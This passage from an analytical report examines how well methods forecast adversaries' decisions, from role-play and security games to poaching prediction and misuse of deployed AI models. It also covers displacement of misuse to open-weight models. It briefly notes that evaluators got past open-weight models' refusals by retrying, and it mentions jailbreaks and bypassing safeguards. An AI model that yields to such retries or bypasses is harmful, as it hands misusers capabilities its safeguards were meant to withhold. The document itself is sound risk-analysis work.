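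Other people read the same descriptions and picked the most likely decision from a list. Some used unaided judgement, and others were game theorists, 21 of the 558 Green had invited. The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists' forecasts and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

The game theorists were more accurate than the role-players in one conflict, by 84% to 76%. In it, a drug manufacturer had to decide how to respond to evidence against its drug Panalba. The role-play included only the company's board, not the consumers or the regulator. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, removed this case, arguing that role-playing suits conflicts in which the parties interact. Without this case, the game theorists' accuracy falls to 28%, the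 same as chance, and the role-players' accuracy falls to 61%.

Armstrong had argued for that restriction before Green's study came out, so he did not invent it for this case, but he knew how it would change the results when he applied it. He was also not neutral. Much of the role-playing data came from his own earlier research, and he discloses that, with the editor's permission, he promised Green acceptance in advance, provided that Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns.

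Other commentators, including the game theorists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to study: a dispute over one employee's pay grade, a telecoms takeover, and the 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over Euphrates water. The game theorists got 75% of their forecasts right on the water dispute and none on the takeover. Over all eight conflicts, excluding Panalba, they did no better than students using unaided judgement.

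These studies leave open whether just imagining the other side's position would work as well. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 postgraduate naval officers, whom they counted as experts, and 103 students to forecast nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation. The officers were right 31% of the time and the students 33%.

| Study | Conflicts | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role thinking | Role-playing |
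|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, original set | 6 | 27% | 28% | 37% | – | 64% |
| Armstrong, without Panalba | 5 | 28% | 27% | 28% | – | 61% |
| Green, enlarged set | 8 | 28% | 31% | 31% | – | 62% |
| Green and Armstrong | 9 | 28% | – | – | 31–33% | 60% |

The four rows share most of their conflicts, so they are not independent confirmations. The published summary of *Role Thinking* reports a "small improvement" on chance, but the authors' own copy has "lack of improvement". The second seems more accurate, because a difference of three to five points is well within the noise when each group has about a hundred forecasts.

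This casts some doubt on ARA, which also asks the forecaster to see the decision as the opponent sees it. But role thinking is less structured. Nobody asked the naval officers for a threshold or a chance of success, or combined their answers with a formula, so a structured version could still do better. In *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green and Armstrong found that experts using unaided judgement were little better than novices. Comparing a conflict with similar past ones helped more. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45% accuracy for forecasters who used a formal version of this method, called structured analogies.

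Green's evidence has one clear advantage over the Spanish experiment because he treats the conflict as the unit. The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, however many people had taken part. Green's forecast from the most common decision among the role-playing groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three.

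Green acknowledges the study's weaknesses. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and there is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the study tested their judgement rather than game theory itself. For most of the conflicts, the list of possible decisions was also drawn up after the conflict had ended, so a real forecaster would not have had it. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the critics, Green (2002) invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study.

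The developer's problem with the fraud group looks more like Panalba than the nurses' dispute, because the two sides never sit down together. In Panalba, a single case, 76% of role-playing forecasts were correct, compared with 34% for unaided judgement, but the game theorists did slightly better. Role-playing may suit a longer contest in which the group probes the safeguards, loses accounts and adapts. The developer could run ten role-plays and, if the group tries the model in three of them, forecast a probability of 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.14. Green estimates that ten role-plays take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of them spent describing the situation.

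### What a sound test would need

In a better test, the organisers would *preregister* the study by publishing the questions, the rules for resolving them and the planned analysis before anyone gives a forecast. They should choose the questions by a fixed rule, such as using every combination of a named group and a planned release on some list, so that they cannot influence how many resolve yes or no. They should also make sure that the forecasters estimate how likely the opponent thinks he is to succeed.

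The organisers should then compare the recomposed forecasts with a base rate from earlier cases, to test whether the judgements add anything to past frequencies, and with direct forecasts shrunk towards 0.5, to test whether any gain comes only from less extreme probabilities. They should also include role-playing, because it has the best record in conflicts between interacting parties. To measure the effect of reflection, they could ask all forecasters for two direct forecasts and randomly assign them to spend the same amount of time in between either doing the decomposition or reading about the subject.

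The number of questions matters most. The organisers would average the forecasters' Brier scores on each question, take the difference between two methods, and test whether the mean of these differences is zero. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the smallest mean difference worth detecting, the number of independent questions needed is about:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/δ)²

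The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Suppose δ is 0.05, slightly more than a forecaster gains by answering 0.3 instead of 0.5 when 30% of events happen. If *s* is 0.2, the test needs 126 questions. This value of *s* is a guess that a pilot study should check, because if *s* is 0.3, the test needs 283. With three questions and an *s* of 0.2, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.32, which is larger than the gap between a perfect score and the score from always answering 0.5.

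Recruiting more people makes the average score on each question more precise, but it cannot make up for having too few questions. Asking several questions about the same opponent cannot either. If the organisers ask three questions about each fraud group and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they need 1.6 times as many questions, or about 202 instead of 126. General forecasting tournaments are a more practical source. About 30% of the questions in the study that Ríos Insua and colleagues quote involved adversaries. At that share, a tournament of 420 questions would supply the 126.

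Such a tournament would test how well people forecast what an opponent does under the defences he meets. The developer also wants to know what he would have done under different defences, but for any single release she sees only his response to the ones she used. She could partly test forecasts of this kind by asking for them with and without a new safeguard, then switching the safeguard on for a random half of comparable customer groups and comparing the number of attempts in the two halves.

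## How choice models have predicted human attackers

The Spanish experiment covered only three decisions, but researchers who study *security games* have recorded thousands of choices by people playing attackers. In a security game, a defender has too few guards to protect all her targets, so she covers each one with some probability. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks one target.

### The game and two formulas

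The version in most of these studies has eight targets and three guards, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. For each target, the player sees his reward *R* if it is unguarded, his penalty *P* (a negative number) if it is guarded, and the probability *x* that a guard is there. The target's expected value to him is:

U = *x*P + (1 − *x*)R

Standard quantal response puts this value into the logit formula, so the probability that he picks target *t* is:

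q(t) = e^(λU(t)) / Σⱼ e^(λU(j))

In 2013, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected value with a weighted sum of the three numbers on the player's screen:

Û = w₁*x* + w₂R + w₃P

They set λ to 1 and used data from ten games played by 33 people to estimate weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage deters a player as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

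The formula looks odd, because it adds a probability to a prize where a rational player would multiply them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may be following simple rules of thumb. The two formulas can disagree about which target is more popular, as in this invented game with two targets and a λ of 0.76:

| Target | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | Expected value | Standard forecast | Weighted forecast |
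|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | −2 | 3.0 | 77% | 34% |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | −5 | 1.4 | 23% | 66% |

Nguyen and colleagues compared both formulas with people's choices in 100 other games. They counted a formula as fitting a game if the choices did not differ significantly from its forecast at the 5% level. Standard quantal response fitted 8% of the games, and the weighted version fitted 51%. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the sum reduced the weighted version's share to 44%.

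The λ of 0.76 came from an earlier experiment, but refitting it to later games gave 0.77, so the use of an older estimate does not explain the poor result. The weighted version could still improve a lot, since a perfect model would fail this test in only about five games out of 100.

Abbasi, Short and colleagues, in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, found the same ranking in a different game, in which players collected stars from six metro stations while avoiding two patrolling officers. They also point out that the weighted version is mathematically the same as conditional logit, a standard discrete choice model. Letting the model distort probabilities improved the model further, but the distortion was the opposite of what prospect theory, the best-known account of how people misjudge risks, predicts. A forecaster should therefore be wary of assuming that an attacker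 has the textbook biases.

### A defence that does not predict the attacker

A better forecast is only useful to the defender if it leads to a better defence. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that does without a model of how people choose. The defender plans for the attacker's best target, but limits what she would lose if he picked a different one. For every other target *j*, her coverage must satisfy:

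(her value at his best target − her value at *j*) ≤ β × (his value at his best target − his value at *j*)

Suppose the attacker's best target is worth 3 to him and −2 to the defender. Another target is worth 2.5 to him, so he would lose 0.5 by choosing it. If β is 1, his choice may lower her payoff by at most 0.5, so that target must be worth at least −2.5 to her. Small mistakes by the attacker therefore can't do her much harm. Setting β to zero makes her prepare for the worst case, and a very large β gives the ordinary game-theoretic solution.

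Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on 363 people, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings. MATCH did at least as well as a defence designed for standard quantal response in over 90% of the settings, even though they had tuned λ for quantal response and left MATCH's β at 1. Modelling the attacker therefore did not seem to improve the defence.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the contest with the weighted version. Across their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each row below covers 22 sets of payoffs, and a win means the weighted version gave the defender a significantly higher average result than MATCH.

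| Players and game | Source of the weights | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | Online workers, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | Online workers, 8 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | Online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first row is good evidence that modelling people's choices can help. It probably exaggerates how often the choice of method matters, because Nguyen and colleagues picked payoffs for which the methods recommended different defences. When they also gave MATCH the weighted utility and used the choice model to tune β, the weighted choice model had only 5 wins against it, with 14 draws and 3 losses. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing what attackers look at, whichever method uses that knowledge.

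The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. A defence based on the online workers' weights did better against the experts than one designed for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. But its average was higher than MATCH's in only 11 of the 22. Differences were statistically insignificant more often with the experts than with the online workers, which may partly reflect the smaller sample, since at least 45 online workers played each game.

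The experts also came somewhat closer than the workers to maximising expected value, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. The penalty for being caught, relative to coverage, mattered about twice as much to the experts as to the workers. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test weights fitted to their choices. They could test refitted weights in the game with 24 targets, where refitting to 388 choices restored most of the lost advantage. A developer is unlikely to have that many recorded choices by fraud groups that knew their odds.

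None of these games lets the attacker choose not to attack. They therefore test how well a model predicts where people attack, but not how well it predicts whether they attack at all, which is the developer's first question about the fraud group.

Two studies apply similar ideas to computer networks, but neither tests human attackers. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates its attackers, and in *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) people defend a network against software. In Rahman and colleagues' simulations, the defender's results were 46% to 175% better when she planned for quantal response than when she planned for perfect rationality, even when her estimate of λ was wrong. One reason is that networks contain interchangeable machines. The usual theory assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between two targets picks the one that is better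 for the defender, whereas quantal response assumes he is equally likely to attack either. This is a good argument against counting on ties to favor the defender, but it isn't evidence of how people choose.

### From the laboratory to the park

According to Rahman and colleagues, the first field use of quantal response was PROTECT, a system that schedules US Coast Guard patrols in ports. Attacks on ports are too rare to test its forecasts. *Modeling multi-target defender-attacker games with quantal response attack strategies* (2021) fits λ to terrorism records and American security budgets, and reports that quantal response matches the actual allocation of money more closely than game theory does. But this is evidence about how the defender spends, and a government can budget as if attackers followed the model even when they don't.

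Poaching is common enough to test forecasts properly. For years, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park have recorded snares, carcasses and other signs of illegal activity, and researchers divide the park into 2,522 cells of one square kilometre. In *CAPTURE*, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016) explain that the weighted version fell short in such places because it assumed that rangers see every sign of poaching, that poaching in one period does not depend on earlier periods, and that the number of poachers is known. Their model, also called CAPTURE, uses one logistic formula for the chance that poachers attack a cell and another for the chance that rangers notice.

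In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues then compared CAPTURE with a simpler system, INTERCEPT, in which five decision trees vote on whether to flag a cell as a likely target. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the cell. The researchers trained the systems on records from 2003 onwards and tested them on records from 2014 and 2015.

*Precision* is the share of flagged cells in which rangers found poaching, and *recall* is the share of cells with detected poaching that the system flagged. The score in the table is recall squared, divided by the share of all cells flagged, so a system that flags the whole park scores 1.

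| System | Precision 2014 | Recall 2014 | Score 2014 | Precision 2015 | Recall 2015 | Score 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every cell | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 3.52 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE with past patrols | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 3.46 |

The third row matters most for forecasting. Ordinary CAPTURE uses the current period's patrols, which poachers may not know about when they choose where to poach. The variant that uses the previous period's patrols did worse in 2015 than flagging every cell.

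The comparison slightly favours INTERCEPT. Kar and colleagues flagged every cell whose CAPTURE probability was above the average, which marks a great many cells when attacks are rare. They also tried 193 variants of 41 models, and the best of so many will owe part of its score to luck. But INTERCEPT also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that doesn't depend on a single cut-off. For predicting what rangers would find, it scored 0.45 to CAPTURE's 0.33 in 2014, and 0.49 to 0.29 in 2015.

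In the field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas that INTERCEPT had flagged, each about nine square kilometres and rarely patrolled before. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares and one active snare. They recorded 25 findings in total, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas. However, 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding trespassing, there were 6 findings, compared with an average of 2.08, and rangers would probably have found more than usual just by searching a neglected area thoroughly. The test also had no areas with low predictions for comparison. Ford's *Real-World Evaluation and Deployment of Adversary Attack Prediction Models* describes a larger trial, begun in November 2016, that includes them.

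Kar and colleagues conclude that their results raise "a fundamental question about the future of complex behavioral models", such as those based on quantal response. They think CAPTURE was too complex for such sparse and noisy records. They also value the trees because a wildlife expert could read the rules and check whether they made sense.

This evidence counts more against model complexity than against the logit formula. Kar and colleagues suspect that CAPTURE's fitting procedure favoured the part that predicts detection and neglected the part that predicts attacks. In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave seven methods the same simple detection formula and tested them on high-risk parts of two Ugandan parks. Their new generative model, WILDFLOW, had the best average area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.411 in Murchison Falls and 0.205 in Queen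 Elizabeth. Plain logistic regression scored 0.367 and 0.186, ahead of a transformer and a diffusion model in both parks. They did not test decision trees and were still planning their field trials.

### Poachers who move next door

Forecasts of poaching also have to account for how poachers react to patrols. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues fitted a logistic model to ranger records from 2010 to 2016. In the monthly data from Queen Elizabeth National Park, one standard deviation more patrolling in a cell lowered the odds of detecting illegal activity there the next month by about 15%, with patrolling in that next month held constant. In four of five comparisons, past discoveries of illegal activity, mostly snares, had a stronger effect than past patrolling. This makes sense if poachers react to what they see, because they rarely meet rangers (only 111 of 2,063 poaching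 observations were sightings of poachers themselves).

The same study reports deterrence in Murchison Falls, but some of the coefficients are almost identical to those for Queen Elizabeth. For example, the yearly effect of past patrols is −0.306 in both. Two different parks are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so it is safer to count the results as evidence from one park.

Xu and colleagues also found more poaching in a cell after rangers had made more discoveries in the cells around it. They read this as displacement, but clustered poaching would produce the same pattern. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) ran a better test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, using past patrol effort in the neighbouring cells instead of past discoveries. More patrolling nearby went with more poaching, whether the neighbourhood was a block of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or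 7 × 7 cells.

Displacement is the most likely explanation, though rangers don't patrol at random. If they go where they expect poaching to spread, poaching will increase in the neighbouring cells even if no poacher moves. The park has records for both cells, but a developer has none for other companies' models.

### Why the players were easier to predict

A laboratory player chooses among eight or 24 targets, with the payoffs and odds shown on the screen, and researchers can watch dozens of people face the same choice. In the park, researchers have to guess the poachers' payoffs from animal density, terrain and distance to roads, and they may not know whether the poachers are hunting for ivory or meat.

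Few of the records include detected poaching, either. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that poaching was detected in 14.3% of records in Murchison Falls, 4.7% in Queen Elizabeth and 0.36% in a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary. Adding older records helps little, because prices, staffing and the landscape change, and data from older years predict less well.

Like the laboratory player, the fraud group has only a few options, but otherwise it is more like the poachers. It isn't shown its payoffs, may never have seen the safeguards, and makes perhaps one such choice per release. Nguyen and colleagues also fitted their weights to players as a population, so a choice model of this kind is better at estimating how attempts by many groups will be spread across AI models than at predicting what one group will do.

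Undetected attacks may be the most serious problem. Suppose poachers attack two cells equally often, in 40% of months, but rangers detect half of the attacks in the first cell and a tenth in the second. The records will show poaching in 20% of months in the first cell and 4% in the second, so a model fitted to them will estimate that attacks are five times as likely in the first.

A separate formula for detection does not automatically solve this, because a 0.4 chance of attack with a 0.1 chance of detection gives the same 4% chance of a detected attack as a 0.1 chance of attack with a 0.4 chance of detection. Repeated visits can distinguish the two cases. If rangers visit twice in a month and the visits are independent, both visits find something in 0.4% of months in the first case and 1.6% in the second. Kong and colleagues' model uses separate records of each visit in this way.

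A developer could do the same by having two analysts independently review the same sample of accounts. If the second analyst finds fraud in a tenth of the accounts where the first found it, the second is probably missing about 90% of the fraud. The true share could be higher, because a well-disguised account is likely to fool both analysts.

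## Forecasting misuse of a deployed AI model

Because much misuse goes undetected, researchers who forecast it rely heavily on expert judgement. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has made one of the most detailed attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the nonprofit's nine models of cyberattacks, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

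### SaferAI's four factors

Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that 100 groups make 20 attempts each, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the expected damage roughly doubles, to $41 million.

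Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps and multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds, assuming that it fails if any step fails. They first estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, then estimate how it would change if the attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks come from two public benchmarks, so analysts can update the forecast when they know a new model's scores.

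Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make these estimates, and nine accepted. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Even that was a lot of work, since ten factors at five levels of difficulty can require each expert to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as people with different professional backgrounds.

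Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. In some cases, the human experts' estimated increase in total damage was more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, may be partly an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI and so lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that there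 is little data on actual harm from AI for checking such models. Still, a forecast that damage will rise tenfold would be easier to compare with the annual figures than a forecast that it will rise "significantly".

### The choices behind the numbers

The number of attackers and the number of attempts both result from attackers' choices. A gang has to decide that ransomware is better than its other options, and then decide how often to attempt it. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for both numbers, which in ARA terms makes them direct forecasts inside a model that decomposes everything else. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes the related point that the frequency of misuse depends on whether attackers adopt AI tools as well as on what the tools can do.

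The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues offer a simple explanation, which is that a probability of 0.5 can at most double, while a number of attackers can rise tenfold. The quantities also include the harm per success, which depends on much besides the attacker's choices. The disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that attackers' choices are hard to judge directly.

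An analyst using ARA would calculate the number of attackers from their aims and beliefs. Suppose that 1,000 groups have the skills for an attack. As in the earlier hand calculation, their estimates of success lie between 0.2 and 0.6 and their action thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so 281 of them attack. If AI raises every group's estimate by 0.1, the two ranges coincide and 500 groups attack. The number of attackers rises by 78%, although the average estimate of success rises by only 25%.

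But the same AI may also make the groups' other sources of income more profitable. If it raises their thresholds by 0.1 as well, the number of attackers stays at 281. An expert who estimates the number directly has to weigh these two effects in her head. She also has no reason to make the scenarios consistent with each other. Since SaferAI's nine models are separate, a gang that switches from one kind of attack to another can raise the count in the second attack's model without lowering it in the first's.

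The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor for the probability of obtaining that access. This would help, but an attacker whom the developer locks out may still have access to another developer's model.

### Forecasts of biological misuse

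Forecasts of biological misuse often combine many factors in a single number. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on how likely a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was in a given year. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

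In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if society also adopted a package of safeguards. The package would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added.

It included mandatory closed weights for the most advanced models, protection against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Closed weights would largely prevent attackers from switching to an equally good open-weight model, so the experts hardly had to consider such displacement. The 0.4% does not estimate what a single developer's safeguards would achieve while other companies go on releasing open-weight models.

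Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' forecast is taken literally, it should then have risen to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 experts and forecasters a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the respondents and the wording differed, but it is a reason to doubt that people can predict how much a new capability will change their minds.

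Parry and colleagues also checked a forecast against a result. In a randomised trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet only. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks, and 5.2% did. For the internet-only group, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Virologists made the largest error, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do, but it shows that forecasters can be badly wrong about an attacker's chance of success even when they know his goal.

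GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and base rates to estimate the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%. This would rise to 1.0% if AI gave another 10% of science graduates the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped with planning. Such an estimate depends on what share of the newly capable people would want to cause an epidemic, which may differ from the share among people who had the ability before AI.

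### How close anyone has come to the full procedure

No published study appears to have combined ARA with a choice model to forecast AI misuse. Banks and colleagues list applications of ARA to piracy, counterterrorism, cybersecurity and the protection of classifiers, where the attacker targets an AI system with inputs designed to fool it.

The same is true of the nearest application, by Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*. They consider a company that rents out self-driving cars and has two competitors. A criminal gang or a cyberterrorist group can attack the company or a competitor, or do nothing. The ARA simulation of the attacker's choice therefore allows for displacement between targets, although Camacho and colleagues hold the competitors' defences fixed.

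Camacho and colleagues remark that whether attackers use AI makes little difference to their model. That is reasonable for the owner of the cars, who cares mainly about whether an attack comes and how capable it is. But an AI developer needs to know which tool the attacker will choose, because her own AI model is one of the options.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closer to this question by modelling how much effort attackers put into finding a substitute for a model that a developer withholds. The paper assumes that attackers choose the effort that is best for them, but it doesn't account for the forecaster's uncertainty about their aims. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how long attackers take to find a substitute.

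### Displacement to an open-weight model

An invented example shows what the full procedure would add. Each of three types of attacker can misuse the developer's hosted model, misuse an open-weight model, or do neither. The developer then introduces a safeguard that lowers the utility of misusing the hosted model by 0.2 for all three types.

| Type | Share | Hosted | Open-weight | Abstain | Choice before | Choice after |
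|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Hosted | Open-weight |
| B | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Abstain | Abstain |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.35 | Hosted | Hosted |

Misuse of the hosted model falls from 70% to 20%, but misuse of the open-weight model rises from 0% to 50%, so the total stays at 70%. The developer sees misuse fall by more than two-thirds, although the attackers have only switched models. She could not have predicted the switch if she had left the open-weight model out of her list of attackers' options. The forecast is the same whether the percentages describe a population of attackers or her uncertainty about a single attacker.

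A stronger safeguard that lowered the hosted model's utility by 0.3 would lead type C to abstain, and total misuse would fall to 50%. Type A would still switch to the open-weight model, because it prefers that to abstaining and no safeguard on the hosted model can change this preference.

The result also depends on how consistently the attackers choose. If they follow a logit model with a λ of 10 instead of always taking the best option, the original safeguard has these effects:

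| | Hosted | Open-weight | Total misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 19% | 79% |
| After | 22% | 40% | 63% |

Total misuse now falls by 16 percentage points. Hosted misuse falls by 38 points, and displacement accounts for a little over half of that. A forecaster who is unsure whether attackers choose this inconsistently should be just as unsure whether the safeguard reduces misuse at all.

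Even complete displacement can reduce harm if the substitute is less effective for attackers. Suppose that attempts succeed 40% of the time with the hosted model, 25% of the time once it has the safeguard, and 30% of the time with the open-weight model. If every attacker takes his best option, there are 28 successes per 100 attackers before the safeguard and 20 afterwards, 5 with the hosted model and 15 with the open-weight one. Harm falls by 29%, but the developer would record a fall of 82% because its records cover only the hosted model.

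Displacement may also take time, so even a safeguard that deters nobody permanently can give defenders time to prepare. Commey assumes that the wait for an adequate substitute follows an exponential distribution, with an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers. At that rate, 21% of type A would have a substitute after 90 days and 61% after a year. If those still waiting did nothing in the meantime, total misuse would be 30% after 90 days and 51% after a year.

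The open-weight option appeals to some attackers more than others. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two leading open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. AISI could get past the few refusals it met by trying again.

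An open-weight model can still be hard to use. Commey notes that the developer of the very large model Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, although highly motivated attackers are a concern. A forecaster should therefore assign casual misusers and organised groups different utilities for switching to an open-weight model.

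### What one provider's records can show

The analysis of 832 banned accounts that Anthropic published in June 2026 is one of the most detailed records of AI misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, classify what the account holders used Claude for:

| Use | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
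| Collecting data from compromised computers | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

The most common techniques changed little over the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in each half, so the record is useful for some forecasts. If Anthropic keeps detecting and selecting accounts in the same way, about 69 of the next 100 accounts should involve developing attack tools, give or take about nine. Such a forecast can help the company decide what its investigators should learn to recognise.

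Guru and colleagues score each account's risk based on the threat its user poses, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If each half contains about 416 accounts, the standard error of the difference is only three or four percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

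A change in what Anthropic detects is a better explanation for the rise in the share of higher-risk misusers in its sample. Suppose a third of all misusers pose at least a medium risk throughout the year, and Anthropic at first catches every kind equally well. If it then becomes 2.5 times as likely to catch one of these higher-risk misusers as a low-risk one, their share of the sample rises to about 56% without any change in the misusers. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so better record-keeping could have a similar effect.

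Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rising share of higher-risk accounts. They also point out that more people were asking for help with work inside a victim's network, which fits a real increase in risk, but that evidence comes from the same detected accounts. They conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The rising share cannot establish this, because the share can rise while the total falls.

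The figure for moving between machines may also be low either because attackers rarely use AI for this or because they use another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Claude's records would include only the stages for which they used Claude.

### Why the records cannot reveal who was deterred

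Everyone in Anthropic's sample used Claude, so a choice model would fit the sample best if it assigned a probability of 1 to choosing Claude, whatever the attackers thought of the alternatives. The sample can show how people who chose Claude used it, but not why they chose it or how many others chose something else.

Comparing the number of detected misusers before and after a new safeguard does not solve this. Let *N* be the number of potential attackers, *h* the share who misuse the hosted model and *r* the share of those whom the developer detects. She observes only the product:

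detected misusers = *N* × *h* × *r*

In the displacement example, suppose that there are 100 potential attackers and that she detects half of the hosted misuse. She then sees 35 misusers before the safeguard and 10 after it. At least four explanations fit:

| | Hosted misuse | Share detected | Detected | Open-weight misuse | Total misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 50% | 35 | 0 | 70 |
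| Attackers switch | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Attackers give up | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Attackers hide better | 70 | 14% | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Open-weight models improve | 20 | 50% | 10 | 80 | 100 |

In the row where attackers give up, type A's utilities are 0.3 for the open-weight model and 0.4 for abstaining, instead of 0.4 and 0.3, so type A abstains after the safeguard. In the last row, the safeguard has no effect, but a new release raises the open-weight model's utility by 0.15 for everyone. Types A and B then both choose the open-weight model, so total misuse rises to 100 while the developer sees the same drop as before.

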